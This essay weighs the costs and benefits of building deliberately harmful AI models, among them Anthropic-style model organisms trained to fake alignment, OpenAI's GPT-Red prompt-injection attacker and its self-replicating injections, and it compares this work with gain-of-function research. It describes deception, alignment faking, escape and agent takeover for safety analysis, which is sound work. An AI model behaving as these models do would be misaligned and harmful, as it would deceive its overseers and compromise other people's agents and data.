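Some harmful models are useful mainly for what researchers learn from them. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed building models that deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study one species, such as the fruit fly, to learn about others.

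Their main argument is that a model that is good at deception will also pass tests for deception. Researchers can't tell whether their tests work unless they have a model they already know to be deceptive. One proposed experiment goes like this:

1. Give the model a prompt with a bad goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them.
2. Label every training conversation as training, and explain the label in the prompt.
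3. Let the model reason privately, but reward it only for final answers that look helpful, harmless and honest.
4. After training, change the label to one that means real use, and see whether the bad goal comes back.

If the goal comes back, the model has learned to behave well only during training. The researchers would then repeat the experiment but give the model less help, for example by making it work out whether it is in training. The amount of help the model needs to fail this way gives some idea of how close ordinary models are to the same failure.

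Hubinger and colleagues think the research is valuable whether or not it succeeds. If deceptive models are easy to make, researchers gain evidence of a serious problem and models on which to test remedies. If they are hard to make, the problem is probably less serious than people feared. The second conclusion is weaker, because researchers could also fail through lack of skill. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model that was already deceptive might hide its deceptiveness.

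They also answer the objection that such models could themselves do serious harm. Their replies have aged differently:

- The models of 2023 weren't capable enough to do serious harm. The best ones still failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and survive on their own. After the Hugging Face intrusion, developers can no longer assume this of frontier models.
- The research would only fine-tune existing models, which shouldn't make them much more capable. This is still reasonable for a model with a hidden goal, but GPT-Red's training was meant to add skill.
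- Models that stay private can do harm only by influencing the researchers, breaking out or something similar. This leaves out theft.
- Researchers should start early and use the smallest model that can show the fault. This is still good advice, because it keeps u low.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that these objections would be worth reconsidering once the work had made some progress.

OpenAI had a similar plan in 2023. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on aligning superintelligent systems, said in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), that his team wanted to train a model to lie consistently and see whether their tests could tell it from an honest one. He acknowledged that this meant making "the scary thing that we're all trying to avoid".

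Leike's precaution was to give the model a harmless goal, such as tricking a person into saying a catchphrase or secretly running a command that did nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and having them shake your hand as proof that they got in. He ruled out training a model to copy its own weights to the outside world, because the model might become good at it.

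Giving a model a harmless goal works well for studying deception, but it does much less to make an attacker model safe. A prompt injection that gets an agent to send dummy data to an outside server could usually get it to send real data just as easily. The attacker model is dangerous because it can take over agents, and it has to be able to do that to be useful.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, doubted OpenAI's plan because he didn't see how it made the hard parts of alignment any easier. If he is right, the benefit (B) is small, and even a modest risk would outweigh it.

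### Will attackers build such tools anyway?

Defenders of this research often argue that criminals and hostile states will build harmful models whatever safety researchers do. If so, u is lower, because a stolen model gives its thief only a head start, and B is higher, because developers will face attacks they need to prepare for.

The argument that one more harmful model would change little is strongest for models that simply comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues cite public models that people have already fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But the total harm from such models can still be large. According to the same review, modified versions of public image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Releasing the first capable ones may have added a lot of harm.

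The argument is weaker for frontier attackers. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, says in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* that training such an attacker from the published idea is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". This supports publishing the method, but it also means that a stolen copy of GPT-Red would be very valuable to a thief. If a developer claims that outsiders can't rebuild its attacker, it can't consistently claim that losing the attacker would make little difference.

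Individual attacks are easier to rediscover. Wallace and colleagues note that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning at about the same time as OpenAI. Keeping that attack secret would therefore have protected users only briefly. Keeping GPT-Red private matters more, since it can produce new attacks for each new target.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

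The controversial kind of gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to find out how dangerous it could become. Supporters say it helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics say a laboratory accident could start one. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017.

*On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, compares AI development in general to gain-of-function research. The comparison fits deliberately harmful models better, because their developers, like gain-of-function researchers, create a danger in order to defend against it.

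The term "gain-of-function" doesn't fit all deliberately harmful models equally well. A contributor to the online discussion *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* points out that in biology the term covers only certain functions, such as the ability to cause disease or infect new species, so engineering bacteria to produce insulin doesn't count. For AI, the contributor suggests asking which abilities are dangerous to develop, and gives the example of training a model to find software flaws that nobody else knows about. GPT-Red's training was close to this, since the model earned rewards for finding new ways to take over agents, but the DExperts anti-expert gained no dangerous ability.

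The comparison with virus research fails in ways that make AI research look safer. A virus that escapes can spread by itself, while a stolen model usually needs somebody to run it. Developers can also fix a vulnerable model on their own servers and move every user to the new version, which is much quicker than vaccinating a population.

The most important difference between building harmful models and engineering viruses is whether the danger would exist without the research. A virus engineered in a laboratory might never have appeared in nature, but prompt injections already exist, and the models that attacked real systems in July 2026 came from ordinary development. Studying a danger early is easier to justify if it is coming anyway. The case against building harmful models is therefore strongest for someone who believes both that misaligned models are unlikely to arise by accident and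 that one escape could be catastrophic.

Other differences make AI research look more dangerous. A thief can copy weights perfectly, and can aim an attacker model at chosen victims, which is hard to do with a contagious virus. Fixes also don't reach everyone, because nobody can update copies of a public model that people have already downloaded.

The text GPT-Red writes may be the closest thing to an escaped virus. Its self-replicating injections, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, spread between simulated agents without further help from the model. A developer could keep GPT-Red's weights secure and still cause an outbreak by letting one of these injections reach a real inbox, so p has to cover the model's output too.

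### Published methods and false confidence

Other harms belong in c because they occur even if the model never escapes. For example, publishing the method saves other people the work of developing it. In the hypothetical attacker example, raising c from 0 to 4 lowers the break-even chance of escape from 2% to 1.2%.

The risk from publishing the GPT-Red method seems modest, because the companies with enough resources to copy it are also the ones most likely to use it for defence. The paper also prints several attacks that worked on OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. These examples show other developers what to look for, and they are much less useful to a criminal than a model that can adapt its attacks to the target.

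The second harm is false confidence in the protected model. Suppose training against an attacker cuts an agent's failure rate from 5% to 0.5%. If the reassured owner then gives the agent access to 20 times as much money, the expected loss doubles. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Nikhil Kandpal, another of GPT-Red's creators, making the related point that as models become more autonomous, "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows".

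Testing an agent with an attacker model can create false confidence, most likely about the kinds of attack the model is bad at. GPT-Red is weaker at long conversations and at hiding instructions in images, and The Next Web reports that human testers still find problems it misses. An owner who judged an agent by GPT-Red's results alone could miss vulnerabilities in these areas. Any test carries this risk, but people may trust the results more when the attacker is famous.

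### Who gains and who bears the risk?

An attacker model mainly protects the models trained against it. GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against an older GPT-5 model and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and its customers get most of that benefit, but other people get some too, for example when an agent that handles their data becomes harder to fool.

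A thief, by contrast, could use GPT-Red against anyone's agents. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against OpenAI models that it hadn't trained on. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models, so people who are slow to upgrade would be more exposed. The published results don't appear to include success rates against other companies' models, which would matter most to outsiders.

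The invented attacker case shows how this split can distort a decision. Suppose that the owner and its customers receive 8 of the 10 units of benefit but would suffer only 50 of the 500 units of harm:

| | Owner and customers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harm if the model gets out | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Break-even chance of escape | 16% | 0.4% | 2% |
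| Net result at a 5% chance | +5.5 | −20.5 | −15 |

If the chance of escape were 5%, even an honest and careful owner would reasonably want to go ahead, though the world as a whole would lose. The owner would also have too little reason to pay for better security, since most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people.

Sharing the attacker's findings with other developers could change the result. Suppose the owner does this privately, other developers use the findings to protect their models, and the benefit to everyone else rises from 2 to 6. A stolen attacker would then face stronger targets, so suppose the harm to everyone else falls from 450 to 150. The total benefit is now 14 and the total harm 200, which raises the break-even chance of escape to 7%. At a 5% chance, the world gains 4, although everyone outside the company still loses 1.5.

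Running GPT-Red against other companies' models would be more useful than sharing a fixed list of attacks, but competitors would have to give OpenAI access to systems they haven't released. Shared attacks could also leak from any company that receives them.

Some disclosures help even if no model is retrained. Cross reports that after OpenAI described the self-replicating injections, outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents can write to files or send messages. Companies can do this with any model.

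The split also affects who should estimate the risk. Developers currently judge B, p and u for their own models, and the researchers who are least worried about a project are the most likely to work on it. Hubinger, for instance, was leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team when he spoke to Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). He has a professional interest in the work continuing, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong. Leike, then at OpenAI, made the general point in 2023 that "it's so easy to convince yourself" of things you have an incentive to believe, and argued that audits should be independent of the company.

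In 2015, biologists who did gain-of-function experiments wrote a joint article with biosecurity specialists who wanted more scrutiny of that work. *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* includes a reader's recommendation of the article as a guide to where the two sides disagreed. A similar joint article on attacker models, with figures for how likely they are to be stolen and how often their attacks succeed against other companies' systems, would tell readers more than a developer's assurance that it keeps the model private.

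### When a net loss is likely

A harmful model can be a net loss even if it could never hurt anyone. For example, if a prompt alone makes an assistant as safe as using an unsafe copy would, the copy's benefit, B, is about zero, while its running cost makes c positive.

The more serious losses involve models with rare and dangerous skills. A net loss becomes likely under any of these conditions, especially in combination:

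- An untrained attacker or a simulation would find most of the same weaknesses.
- The developer can't protect the weights against the people most likely to want them.
- The harm would be irreversible. A leaked model that could help design a biological weapon might do damage that no later update could undo.
- The developer keeps the model long after it has stopped producing benefits.
- The attacks work on other companies' systems, and the developer doesn't help those companies prepare.

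The balance of harm and benefit can also change from one generation of models to the next. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol already fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Training it on more of the same attacks would therefore prevent little further harm. A stronger attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses, but it would also do more damage if somebody stole it. OpenAI would need a new justification for building it, and would first need to test how many of those weaknesses its newest ordinary model could find when prompted to attack.
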